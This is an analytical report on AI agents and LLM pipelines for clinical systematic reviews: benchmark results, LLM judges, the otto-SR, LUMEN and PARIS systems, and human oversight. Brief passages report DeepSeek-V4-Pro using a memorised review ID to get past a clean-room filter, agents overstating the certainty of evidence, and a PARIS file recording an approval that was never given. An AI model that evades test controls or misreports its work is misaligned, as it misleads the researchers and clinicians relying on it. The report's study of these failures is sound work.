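Scores with the review available are much higher than those on SciConBench, but the two scales aren't comparable. Gumus checks answers for a few key points and doesn't deduct for additional true facts. The test included no commercial models, so it doesn't show how they would do.

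When the review was available, the agents retrieved it in 83% to 87% of runs and mostly reported what it contained, but on average they retrieved only 4% to 6% of the references it listed. Of the answers by agents that had read the review, 2.3% scored below the pass threshold of 0.6, all because of citation penalties. When the agent never retrieved the review, 29.8% of answers failed. In one such case, qwen3.8 read a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its record as replaced by newer reviews. The model didn't look for them and reported low certainty, while the current review had found with high certainty that there was no difference.

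Reading the review probably helped the agents, because the difference remained when Gumus compared runs on the same question. Comparing runs across different questions could be misleading, since agents chose what to read and questions with an easily found review may also be easier to answer.

### How much of the drop comes from the test itself

Each agent could exchange at most 40 messages with its tools per question, and an unanswered question scored zero. In the clean room, 43 of the 160 runs ended without an answer because the agents kept rewording their searches instead of reading what they had found. Gumus repeated the 24 questions on which any agent had reached the limit, with three of the agents and 80 messages:

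| Agent | 40 messages | 80 messages | Review can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 0.275 | 0.569 | 0.884 |
| qwen3.8 | 0.379 | 0.451 | 0.857 |
| ornith-1.5 | 0.113 | 0.400 | 0.804 |

The 40-message limit had clearly lowered the scores, and it also affected the ranking. With 80 messages, muse-glimmer matched the score nemotron-3.5-super had achieved on these questions with 40. Some of the gain may be luck, because the questions were chosen for having gone badly the first time. Of the 42 runs by these agents that the limit had cut off, 15 finished within 40 messages on the second attempt. Raising the limit left most of the gap between these scores and the scores with the review available.

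Even a perfect agent might not have closed that gap. Answers were supposed to include the pooled effect and its interval, but the agents could only search and read abstracts, and they had no statistics package. An answer that lacks only the effect size can score at most 10 of 12 points, or 0.83. The reviewers had also read full texts and rated the trials' risk of bias. In a sample of 17 failed clean-room answers, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review, and in all 10 the agent had accurately reported what the permitted evidence showed. So the clean-room scores are fair evidence that these agents can't replace a review, but they aren't a good measure of how well the agents reason.

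Clean rooms can also leak, which raises the scores. Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand and found that their filter had removed every copy of the Cochrane reviews but missed a few indirect sources, such as news coverage. They later found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used a review's identification number, which it had memorised, to fetch the article from a database that the filter didn't cover. They have since blocked this route. Earlier versions of a review can also get through the filter. In Gumus's test with the review available, every agent scored 0.03 to 0.15 points higher on questions where an earlier version had reached the same conclusion than on questions with no earlier version.

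### Wording that is too strong for the evidence

Gumus requires the wording to match the GRADE rating: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low. With the review available, agents failed this criterion in 19% to 33% of runs, more often than any other. The wording was too strong in 78% of the answers that failed. Typically, an agent wrote that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty and the correct wording was "may make little or no difference".

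The agents had the information they needed. In 92% of the runs that failed on wording, the answer gave an acceptable certainty rating elsewhere. Of the 639 answers by agents that had read the review, 18% still overstated the effect. Agents failed on wording most often where it needed a "may" or "probably", in 48% of runs on low-certainty questions and 29% on moderate ones, compared with 10% on high and 5% on very low.

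This is less serious when someone reads the whole answer, including the rating, than when someone copies only the first sentence into a guideline or patient leaflet and leaves the rating out. Across both conditions, nearly half of the overstated answers plainly stated that there was little or no difference. Gumus has left it to physicians to decide whether these answers should lose the point. If physicians decide they shouldn't, the failure rate will fall considerably.

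When the review was available, only 2% to 4% of runs failed the criterion for GRADE ratings. This is weak evidence that the agents can rate certainty well, because they could usually copy the rating from the review, and the criterion accepts an answer one level too high or too low. Of the 65 questions, 55 have evidence rated high, moderate or low, so a program that always answered "moderate" would have passed on 85% of them.

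### Treating Cochrane as the right answer

All three tests count disagreement with the Cochrane review as an error by the model, even if the review is mistaken. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) reports that re-analysis with the otto-SR system changed the statistical significance of results in 3 of 12 Cochrane reviews.

An agent can also lose points because it has newer trials than the reviewers had. The SciConBench filter lets agents see studies published up to the day the review appeared, but reviewers finish their search well before that. Gumus avoided this in the clean room by using the date of the reviewers' search as the cutoff.

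Neither SciConBench nor EvidenceAgentBench has scores from independent experts, so nobody knows how far an agent's 0.411 is from a realistic human score. Jung and colleagues submitted the review authors' conclusions for 100 reviews as if an agent had written them, and these scored 0.95. Those conclusions were also the reference standard, so the result shows only that the scoring system gives a high score to a near-perfect answer. Independent experts would choose different facts to report and would probably score much lower, even if they agreed with the review authors on everything important. Hamilton's replications likewise matched the original reviews in direction but often not in the exact numbers.

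These objections apply less to the comparison between conditions. The reference standard is the same whether or not the review is hidden, so its mistakes can't easily explain why scores fell for every system.

### Models as judges

SciConBench has too many facts for people to check. Experts needed about six minutes for each fact, and o3-deep-research alone produced about 8,000 in the clean room. Jung and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and compared it with two doctors on 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, leaving out a few that served as examples in the prompts:

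| | Precision: agreement | κ | AC1 | Recall: agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 69.1% | 0.519 | 0.545 | 83.2% | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Expert and model, average | 69.5% | 0.512 | 0.560 | 85.4% | 0.695 | 0.723 |

The model's judgements matched the experts' about as often as the experts' matched each other's. For precision, that still meant disagreement on three facts in ten, so a single verdict that an agent contradicted the review is not very reliable, whether it comes from a doctor or a model. Averages over thousands of facts are more reliable, unless the judge consistently favours one style of answer. In an error analysis, the model sometimes failed to recognise two clinical terms as synonyms, which could disadvantage agents that paraphrase more.

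The judge's accuracy is also less certain than it seems. For precision, the team tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings and chose the one that scored best on these same facts, with an F1 of 0.837 against the doctors' agreed labels. With the same model and prompt but a slightly different temperature, a setting that controls randomness, the F1 was 0.743 or 0.728. Some of the chosen combination's lead was probably luck, and testing it on new facts would show how much.

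No physician has checked the grading in EvidenceAgentBench, although Gumus has set aside 52 answers for physicians to grade without knowing which model wrote them. So far, the only check has been a second model judge from a different model family. It agreed with the first on 94% of decisions about answers written with the review available, and the two found almost the same rate of wording errors (28% and 26%). But in a subset made up mostly of clean-room answers, the second judge penalised 43% for citing an irrelevant source, while the first penalised 1%. This criterion alone changed how the agents ranked. The judges may also share mistakes that a physician would notice.

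Simple checks can expose some of a judge's errors. When Gumus submitted empty answers, the judge initially counted 14 of 30 as refusals, so the refusal criterion needed rewording. Software now checks whether the agent retrieved each cited source, because the judge had accepted some sources the agent hadn't retrieved and rejected some it had.

Automated graders seem to have the most trouble where experts do. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares an automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 decisions about answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The grader's F1 was 0.968 on clinical calculations but 0.848 on whether answers applied the evidence correctly. The physicians also agreed least on applying evidence, with κ between 0.48 and 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the grader. The paper warns against concluding that the grader is better than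 the physicians, since the criteria were ambiguous and few answers met them.

### OpenEvidence and Google's AI answers

Jung and colleagues also put their 268 questions to three services that the public or doctors already use. OpenEvidence is a search assistant for clinicians, Google AI Overview appears above ordinary search results, and Google AI Mode answers in a chat. The team asked each service for a one-paragraph conclusion that discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, and did not hide the Cochrane reviews from any of them.

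| Service | F1 | Facts contradicted by the review | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did about as well as o3-deep-research had with the reviews available, covering 52% of the facts in the authors' conclusions. The Google services covered about a third. As with o3-deep-research, the large share of answers with a contradiction is partly due to their length, but a reader should still check the source of any sentence in such an answer before relying on it.

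The availability of the reviews doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the services failed to interpret the evidence, because a service may never have retrieved the review. In Gumus's test, most answers that failed came from agents that had not read it. A service that misses the current review needs better search, while one that finds the review but misreports it needs better checking of its text. Users can guard against both problems by checking the answer against the Cochrane review's conclusion themselves.

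## Systems that carry out a whole review

Readers can check an AI answer against a Cochrane review only if the review exists and is up to date. Several groups have built systems that chain the steps described so far in order to produce or update a review. The systems differ in how much they cover and how well their developers have tested them:

| System | Starts with | Ends with | Role of people | Evidence so far |
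|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | Uploaded search results | Pooled results | Two people check discrepancies | Tests against human researchers and 12 Cochrane reviews |
| LUMEN | A PICO question | Pooled results and a draft article | Check a list of disputed records | Comparison with published results on 13 outcomes |
| meta-pipe | A topic | Pooled results and a draft article | Five decisions | None yet |
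| PARIS | A research goal | A draft article without pooled results | Three decisions | Two audited runs |

### How the steps are chained

Each system is a pipeline, in which every step uses the output of earlier ones. LUMEN, which Huang and Lin ran with the models of March 2026, divides the main steps like this:

| Step | Who does it | What the next step receives | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
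| Search strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Queries and eligibility criteria | – |
| Abstract screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini | A rating from each model | Claude settles disagreements |
| Full-text screening | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The eligible articles | – |
| Data extraction | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three passes | A table with supporting passages | GPT-5.4 settles differences between passes |
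| Analysis plan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A list of results to pool | – |
| Pooling | Statistical software | Pooled effects and intervals | – |
| Draft article | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | GPT-5.4 checks the citations |

The check on screening is more independent than the check on extraction. Two models from different companies screen the abstracts, so one can catch a mistake that only the other makes. For extraction, Gemini reads each article three times, which catches random slips but not a misreading it makes every time.

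*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline that uses only Claude models. Claude screens every abstract twice, and a person has to review the criteria if κ between the two passes is below 0.60. Lin and Yeh rightly call this a test of stability rather than of agreement between raters, because the two passes will still match if the model misunderstands a criterion in the same way both times.

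The files that pass between steps can also prevent errors. In meta-pipe, the article template takes the pooled effects directly from the statistical software's output, so no model has to retype them. Meta-pipe's documentation also sets rules on file formats, but no program enforces them yet. AgentSLR, the system for reviews of infectious diseases, does enforce such rules when it extracts data.

Lin and Yeh require human decisions at five points, but their text and table differ on the fifth. Both include the scope of the review, disputed screening decisions, the type of analysis and the GRADE ratings. The text adds interpretation of the results, while the table adds a check of flagged data. A team that followed only the text might pool numbers that nobody had checked. Lin and Yeh have not yet tested the pipeline's accuracy, and their cost estimate of $15 to $30 per review is a projection from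 Claude's prices.

### How losses multiply

A pipeline can lose many studies even if every step works well. Suppose that 100 eligible studies exist, that the search and both screening stages each keep 95% of those that reach them, and that extraction gets 93% of values right:

| After this step | Share kept or correct | Out of 100 eligible studies |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 95% | 95 found |
| Abstract screening | 95% | 90 left |
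| Full-text screening | 95% | 86 left |
| Extraction of one value | 93% | 80 with that value right |

Pooling results usually requires more than one value per study. A mean difference requires six: the number of patients, the mean and the standard deviation in each of two groups. If errors were independent, all six would be correct in 65% of the extracted studies, or about 55 of the original 100. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in confusing papers.

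Better screening can recover only some of the lost studies. If both screening stages kept 99% of eligible studies, 93 would reach extraction instead of 86, but the review would still lack the five that the search missed.

Lin and Yeh make a similar calculation for ten stages, each 95% accurate, and get 60%. They consider this far too pessimistic, since people correct some errors and statistical software doesn't make the kind of errors a language model does. They also point out that a wrongly excluded study doesn't cause errors in later stages, but its absence can still change the result. Without trial B, the pooled effect in the painkiller example would be −2.31 instead of −1.35.

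### What otto-SR did in four phases

Lin and Yeh regard the tests of otto-SR as a standard that meta-pipe has yet to meet. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto leads the otto-SR team, which includes Bobrovitz. The team posted the first version of its paper in June 2025 and later revised it. According to the developers' web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs to Markdown, GPT-4.1 screens the records and o3-mini-high extracts the data. Newer models have since replaced all three.

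The revised abstract by Bobrovitz and the rest of the team describes four phases:

| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Data extraction | 4,495 values from 495 studies in 7 reviews | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | AC2 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for Newcastle–Ottawa, 0.74 for QUADAS-2 | No comparison group |
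| Re-run of Cochrane reviews | 146,276 records from 12 reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 in the original reviews |

The Newcastle–Ottawa scale is for observational studies, and QUADAS-2 is for studies of diagnostic tests. Users upload the search results themselves, so these figures don't include studies that a poor search strategy missed.

### Screening and extraction against graduate-level researchers

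otto-SR missed 3.3% of the eligible studies, while the people missed 18.3%. The revised abstract describes the people as graduate-level researchers, and Bobrovitz's first abstract refers to a traditional workflow with two reviewers. For two people, a sensitivity of 81.7% is low. In Gartlehner's trial, pairs of volunteers found 97.5% of the eligible studies. The volunteers read only abstracts, however, and losses in full-text screening may have contributed to the lower figure here. Two stages that each kept 90% of eligible studies would together keep 81%.

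The reference standard for screening was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts, so the test measured how well otto-SR and the comparison group reproduced those decisions. The original reviewers would score 100% by definition. Even experienced reviewers can fail to reproduce another team's decisions when the criteria are unclear, as in Hamilton's replications. The result is good evidence that otto-SR reproduced the decisions better than these particular researchers did, but weaker evidence that it screens better than an experienced team that knows its own criteria.

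Adjudicators who did not know the source of each answer corrected the original reviewers' data extraction tables before scoring. The corrected tables are a better reference standard than the published ones, though they may still contain mistakes that otto-SR also made. Lin and Yeh caution that the preprint used a language model as a judge, which could misclassify some answers.

The otto-SR extraction test covered about nine values per study, compared with about 148 in Gartlehner's study within reviews. People working without a model were 79.7% accurate in the otto-SR test and 89.0% accurate in Gartlehner's, so otto-SR's lead of 13 percentage points might be much smaller against other reviewers. The gap between the two groups doesn't prove that one was less careful, because the tests used different papers and fields.

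### Why an AC2 of 0.98 needs a table of counts

otto-SR's AC2 of 0.98 for RoB 2 is far higher than the agreement found in other tests. Agreement among the members of Gandhi's panel was 0.71, and agreement between ChatGPT-o3 and the panel was 0.33. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports only fair to moderate agreement between ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane reviewers. otto-SR may be better at this task, but the reference standard and the choice of measure could also explain part of the difference.

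Like AC1, AC2 can be very high when most ratings are the same. For example, if the reference standard rates 92 of 100 trials low risk and eight "some concerns", and a program rates all 100 low risk, AC2 is 0.98 and weighted κ is 0 with quadratic weights, a common way to give partial credit. otto-SR may well have done better than this program, but readers would need the number of trials in each category to tell.

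The reference standard here also came from adjudication, as did the one in Gandhi's test of o3, so adjudication alone doesn't explain the gap. No human researchers rated the same studies in this phase, so the score doesn't show whether otto-SR judges risk of bias better than people do.

### The 12 Cochrane reviews

The re-run is the closest of the four phases to real use. otto-SR screened the records for a whole issue of Cochrane reviews and extracted the data for each review's main analysis. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the usual method of calculating quartiles, an upper quartile of 0.25 means that three of the 12 reviews had at least one study wrongly excluded.

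A promotional page by Bobrovitz's team reports that otto-SR found all 64 of the original studies and 54 more, which would make 118 rather than 114. If otto-SR had missed four of the original studies, the total would be 114, and the interquartile range would also make sense. It would then have found 60 of the 64 (94%), which is still a good result.

Some of the extra studies may be trials that appeared after the original search, rather than ones the original authors missed, because the team updated the reviews as well as reproducing them. The first abstract reports a median of two studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. The average number of extra studies is more than four, so a few reviews must have contributed a large share.

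The new meta-analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one. A small change in the data can do this if the original result was close to the threshold, so readers also need the old and new effect estimates with their confidence intervals. Some human rechecks, including Ford's but not Hamilton's, have had similar consequences.

Two people checked the output before the team pooled it. The revised abstract states that all discrepancies underwent dual human review, so the three changed results are evidence about otto-SR working with human checkers. The first abstract doesn't mention these checks and concludes that language models can "autonomously" conduct reviews with "superhuman performance". The revised abstract uses neither "autonomously" nor "superhuman", but Bobrovitz's conference abstract of May 2026 keeps "superhuman" and also leaves out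 the checks.

It also drops the claim that otto-SR did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. That comparison favored otto-SR. Borah's team cited time logs with a median of 1,110 hours per review. At that rate, 12 reviews would take about six and a half years of 40-hour weeks, rather than 12. Those hours also include tasks that otto-SR doesn't do, such as designing the search, and the two days may not include the time people spent checking discrepancies.

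### Testing by outsiders

The people who built otto-SR also designed and ran its tests. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes the tool as still unreleased in 2026. The librarian who compiled the page had spoken to the developers but could not assess otto-SR in July 2025 because they had no access to it. The page also raises concerns about transparency and rigour but does not support them with a test.

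Some of the published criticism comes from developers of other systems. Huang and Lin object that the otto-SR team reports no costs. Lin and Yeh make the same objection but conclude that the team has shown its pipeline works. In the revised abstract, the team answers part of the criticism by describing the adjudication and the human checks, but this description doesn't replace a test by people with no stake in the product, on reviews the developers have not seen.

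Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues conclude in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that researchers seldom report safeguards that others can verify. Cao is a co-author of the paper.

### What LUMEN costs

Huang and Lin ran LUMEN on five medical questions that already had published reviews. The fees for the models ranged from $19.51 to $29.04 per review, with a median of $22.65, and each run took between about 5 and 11 hours. Most of the money went on two steps:

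| Review | Records screened | Studies included | Abstract screening | Data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants for older people with dementia | 3,756 | 16 | $20.37 | $3.72 |
| Talking therapy for insomnia with depression | 3,172 | 10 | $16.80 | $3.69 |
| Keyhole or open gallbladder surgery | 4,334 | 46 | $5.69 | $9.50 |
| Pneumococcal vaccines | 1,389 | 49 | $7.30 | $10.67 |
| SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure | 4,839 | 11 | $25.00 | $2.92 |

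Cheaper models would usually save the most on screening if few of the records are eligible, and on extraction if many are. The fees don't include the time people spend defining the question, checking the output and interpreting the results, which would quickly cost more than $23.

### Where extra models helped LUMEN

Huang and Lin conclude that using several models hurts screening but is essential for extraction. On the 4,314 labelled records described earlier, LUMEN's three-model method and Claude alone each found 36 of the 38 eligible studies, but the three-model method kept about 1,035 ineligible records, compared with 257 for Claude. On a second set of 4,757 records, both found nine of ten eligible studies, and the three-model method again kept more ineligible ones.

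The extra models therefore added reading without finding more studies. This result doesn't show that a second model is always harmful in screening, because it also depends on LUMEN's voting rule and the two weaker models. LUMEN used Claude only to settle disagreements and told it to lean towards inclusion. Claude alone cost $34.71 on the second set, compared with $2.88 for the three-model method.

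For extraction, Huang and Lin compared LUMEN's three passes with a single pass by Gemini and a single pass by Claude. They counted how many meta-analyses each method's data allowed them to run:

| Method | Meta-analyses possible |
|---|---|
| Three passes by Gemini, with GPT-5.4 settling differences | 34 |
| One pass by Gemini | 22 |
| One pass by Claude | 6 |

Claude did badly largely because it copied each outcome's name from the article. If three trials used different names for the same outcome, the software treated them as three outcomes and could not pool the results. A list of standard names in the prompt might have solved this without extra passes, so calling those passes "essential" is too strong. In the test on intercropping papers, a single direct prompt did better than more complex methods.

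Gemini's single pass also reversed the direction of one result. It gave an odds ratio of 0.88 for bile duct complications after keyhole surgery, where LUMEN gave 2.15, so a harm looked like a benefit. The two analyses pooled different numbers of studies (17 and 5), which suggests that the single pass may have grouped the outcomes differently rather than misread one number.

The number of possible meta-analyses is also a poor measure of accuracy. LUMEN's 34 meta-analyses include one with a hazard ratio of 1.98 for quality of life in heart failure, an interval from 0.33 to 11.89, and an I² of 99.9%. A hazard ratio compares how soon events happen in two groups, so it makes little sense for questionnaire scores. An expert would probably have refused to pool these data.

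### How far LUMEN's results match published reviews

LUMEN's pooled effects had the same direction as the published ones for all 13 outcomes that Huang and Lin could compare. For heart failure, the four comparable hazard ratios were within 1% of the published values. The results are encouraging, but the trials of SGLT2 inhibitors are an easy test because they are large, consistent and well known. The models may also have learned some of the published results in training.

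Agreement in direction alone is a weak test for the other reviews. In the reviews of antidepressants and insomnia therapy, the interval around every pooled effect included the value for no effect, so the direction was uncertain. In the gallbladder review, LUMEN could not obtain the PDFs of 9 of the 15 studies in the published review, so at least 40 of the 46 studies it included were different. All four comparable outcomes still had the same direction, so a pipeline can evidently pass this test without most of the original studies.

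Agreement between LUMEN's two screening models also looks better in the main text than in the supplement. The main text gives a κ of 0.62 to 0.76, but the supplement adds a κ of 0.21 for the heart-failure review. Huang and Lin say this value is low because the large majority of records were ineligible. They prefer an adjusted measure, which gives 0.93 but has the same weakness as AC1.

### What an audit of PARIS found

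PARIS (Cruz and colleagues, November 2026) produces scoping reviews, which map a field rather than estimate an effect. A "conductor" agent starts each of 15 specialised agents, gives it the earlier files and checks that its output exists and has the right format. The pipeline stops for a person to decide on borderline papers, judge whether the collection of papers is adequate, and decide on the article's outline.

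Cruz and colleagues audited two automated reviews from October 2026. The first used Claude Opus 5.5 to review research on chatbots in higher education and included 100 of 388 records. The second used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review research on methods for automating reviews and included 123 of 131 records. Neither review was medical, but the failures they found could also occur in a medical review.

In the second run, the search agent received shortened web pages and captured only the first five or six results of most queries. It also saved one-sentence paraphrases, with a median length of 68 characters, instead of the abstracts. The screening agent and all later steps that needed abstracts used these paraphrases. The conductor's checks did not stop the run because a file can have the right format but contain the wrong text. Another agent then lost two accepted papers while merging the lists.

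PARIS gives each collection of papers a score from 0 to 100, based on features such as citation links, publication dates and the share of records included. The first run scored 74.6, and the accompanying report showed that only one paper was from before 2023. A second search raised the number of pre-2023 papers to 19 and the score to 81.9. The report was more useful than the score, which would have been 74.0 with a different setting for citation links. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a collection can also score well when relevant studies are missing.

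A reviewer agent checks the draft against the saved files. In the first run, it confirmed that every citation was in the dataset and found 14 minor problems, including a false statement about which studies had used language models. In the second run, it missed inconsistent record counts and accepted the collection's score as a substitute for assessing risk of bias. The reviewer and the writer were both Claude models, so they may miss the same errors. Cruz and colleagues don't treat the reviewer's favourable verdicts as evidence of quality, and they have not yet compared PARIS with human reviews.

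The human checkpoints also worked less well than planned. In the first run, the researcher twice told the conductor to decide on the borderline papers itself. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule and, in the first round, did not follow the screening agent's recommendation on 12 of 48 papers. In the second run, one file records that the user approved the outline, but the outline is still marked as awaiting approval.

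## Human checking, field trials and standards for use

The human checkpoints in PARIS achieved little when the researcher told the system to make the decisions itself. Even a diligent checker can correct only the mistakes that appear in the material they look at, so how a team divides the work between people and models strongly affects which mistakes can be corrected.

### Four ways to divide the work

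| Arrangement | Errors a person can catch | Errors that stay unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts and a person verifies | Wrong values, unsupported ratings, ineligible records that the model kept | Eligible records that the model rejected, many missing values, anything the person accepts on trust |
| The model replaces one of two reviewers | Mistakes on which the person and the model differ | Mistakes that both make |
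| The model flags possible mistakes in a person's finished work | Slips that the model flags | Slips that the model repeats or overlooks |
| The model works alone and a person audits a sample | Frequent errors, such as a column that is always misread | Most of the rare errors |

In the first arrangement, the errors a person can catch depend on the step of the review. In the earlier screening example with 10,000 records, a person who reads the 1,034 that the model kept will remove the ineligible ones but never see the two eligible studies it rejected. In data extraction, the checker can compare every extracted value with the article but may overlook values the model left out.

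When a model replaces one of two reviewers, the remaining reviewer decides before seeing the model's answer. Disagreements then expose mistakes by either of them. Replacing that person with a second model would give less protection if models tend to decide alike. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Mäntylä, 2026) tested eight newer models on the SESR-Eval benchmark and found an average agreement (AC1) of 0.83 between them, although easy rejections may account for part of this. The newer models also scored hardly better than seven older ones, averaging 0.365 compared with 0.347 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Medical reviews may give different results, but a team shouldn't assume that a newer model needs less checking.

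The third arrangement suits rapid reviews, where teams take shortcuts, such as using a single screener, to finish sooner. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, suggest that a model re-examine the abstracts this screener rejected. Suppose the screener performs like the average volunteer in Gartlehner's earlier trial, with a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2%. Of the 10,000 records, the screener would reject about 7,890, including five of the 40 eligible studies. A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% would flag about 790 of the rejected records, including nearly all of the five lost studies. The screener could recover these by rereading the 790 abstracts, whereas a second person would have to read thousands. This assumes the model's mistakes are unrelated to the screener's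 and that the screener recognises an eligible study on second reading.

An audit can estimate the error rate, but it corrects few of the errors. At 148 values per trial, a review of 30 trials has 4,440 values. If 2.5% of them contain major errors, an audit of a tenth of the table will find about 11 of the 111 errors and leave about 100 in place. The estimated error rate will also be imprecise, with a range of about 1% to 4%. A team could get more from the same effort by checking every number that enters the main meta-analysis, which is only 180 numbers for a mean difference in 30 trials. The audit sample could then come from the other fields.

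### Deference to the model

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. The test of TRoB-1, the model for rating risk of bias, could not show whether the clinicians deferred to the model or agreed with it.

Planting errors in a model's advice gives a clearer test of human checking. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six patient cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. One group saw only the advice. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three models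 of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the second group scored significantly higher.

This suggests that people check more carefully when they are shown where to look. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, and a traffic light based on other models will miss errors that those models share. Half of the diagnostic cases in the trial contained an error, whereas someone checking an extraction table may go through dozens of correct values before finding a wrong one, which makes it harder to stay alert.

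Reviewers can begin deferring to a model before they check anything. Macnamara (2026) argues that even a model that only locates key passages may lead a researcher to favour the highlighted text over the rest of the article. A model that also extracts the information could make this worse. This matters for systems such as ReviewPilot, which attach a quotation to every value, because a checker who reads only the quotation may miss a column heading or footnote that changes what the number means.

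A review team can also plant errors to measure how much it defers to a model. Suppose the team inserts 20 wrong values into the model's table, and the checker finds 12 of them along with 30 genuine errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, the checker catches about 60% of errors, so the table originally had about 50 genuine errors and about 20 remain. The team must then remove the planted errors that the checker missed.

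### Time saved once people have checked

A model may finish in minutes, but people still have to prepare and test the prompt and check the output. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings about AI search tools, this work can cancel out the time saved, and faster searches may be less sensitive.

In Homiar's living review of dopamine drugs, whether the team's screening prompt saves time overall depends on the number of records. At two to five minutes per record, the prompt would save one reader between 9 and 23 hours on an update with 325 records, the size of the review's second update. Two to five such updates would make up for the 30 to 40 hours of preparation. A single search with 10,000 records would save more time than the preparation took.

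Data extraction is more promising for a single review, because Gartlehner's study within reviews found a median saving of 41 minutes per study even with a human checker. Savings also depend on how the team would otherwise have worked. Using a model as the second reviewer saves time in a Cochrane review, where it replaces a person, but in a rapid review that would have had only one reviewer, it adds work while reducing errors.

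### How the CESAR trial works

The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR) is meant to measure both accuracy and time in real reviews. Gartlehner leads it, with funding from Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. The published protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

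CESAR borrows its design from adaptive platform trials, which compare several treatments with one shared control group. Researchers can drop a treatment that does badly and add a new one without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools, and the control is the usual method, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently. The researchers test each tool both with human involvement and fully automated. If they report the two sets of results separately for the same tasks, readers could see how much human involvement adds, which few evaluations have measured.

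Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a talk from April 2026, gave the plan as 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews over six to eight months. The reviews are a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers take those that are available. They allocate tools by block randomisation, which assigns them at random within small groups of reviews so that each tool gets a similar number. The outcomes are:

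- **Accuracy**, including sensitivity, precision and the share of records that a tool keeps.
- **Stability**, from ten separate runs of each fully automated task within one day.
- **Time** from the start of a task to the verified output, so that checking counts.
- **Usability**, from a standard questionnaire and open questions.
- **Consequences of errors** for the meta-analyses and the certainty ratings.

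Errors fall into three grades. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. A moderate error may affect how someone interprets the data without leading to a wrong conclusion, and an inconsequential difference most likely does neither. Reading a standard error as a standard deviation, as in trial C, could easily be a major error, while writing "3 months" for "12 weeks" would be inconsequential.

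Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, considers the study's main novelty to be its focus on the consequences of errors. Many people accept AI as long as it doesn't change a review's conclusions, but Gartlehner knows of no earlier study that quantified the risk that it will. Researchers have done something similar for human errors, for example by rerunning meta-analyses without the studies that single screeners had missed.

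The choice of updates limits what CESAR can show. The review team already has criteria that worked in the previous version, and an update may add very few studies. Homiar's two updates added one study and two studies. With 15 such reviews and two tools, each tool's sensitivity might rest on a few dozen eligible studies at most. Gartlehner describes the analysis as exploratory, which seems right for a trial of this size. Ten runs in one day will reveal random variation but not the effect of a vendor changing the underlying model a few months later.

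### Rules for dropping a tool

CESAR has two limits for each main measure, and crossing either one is enough for the researchers to stop using a tool:

| Measure | Limit for the estimate itself | Limit for the upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity, full texts only | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | Below 90% | Below 98% |
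| Major errors in data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | Below 57 | Below 75 |

There is no agreed standard for how good a tool must be, so the researchers took two sensitivity limits from a survey of what users expect. Three-quarters of users expect a sensitivity above the first limit, and only a quarter expect one above the second. The second limit removes a tool only if the upper end of the interval around its estimated sensitivity falls below that limit. This is generous to tools with little data, because their intervals are wider. For example, a tool that finds 36 of 40 eligible studies and one that finds 360 of 400 both have a sensitivity of 90%, but the first stays because its interval reaches 97%, while the second is removed because its interval reaches only 93%.

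The row on major errors is harder to interpret. For errors, the optimistic end of an interval is the lower end, but Gartlehner's slide lists the upper end for all the measures. In Gartlehner's earlier study, the people working without AI made major errors in 2.7% of the data elements, so they would have failed the rule if it were taken literally but passed if it used the lower end.

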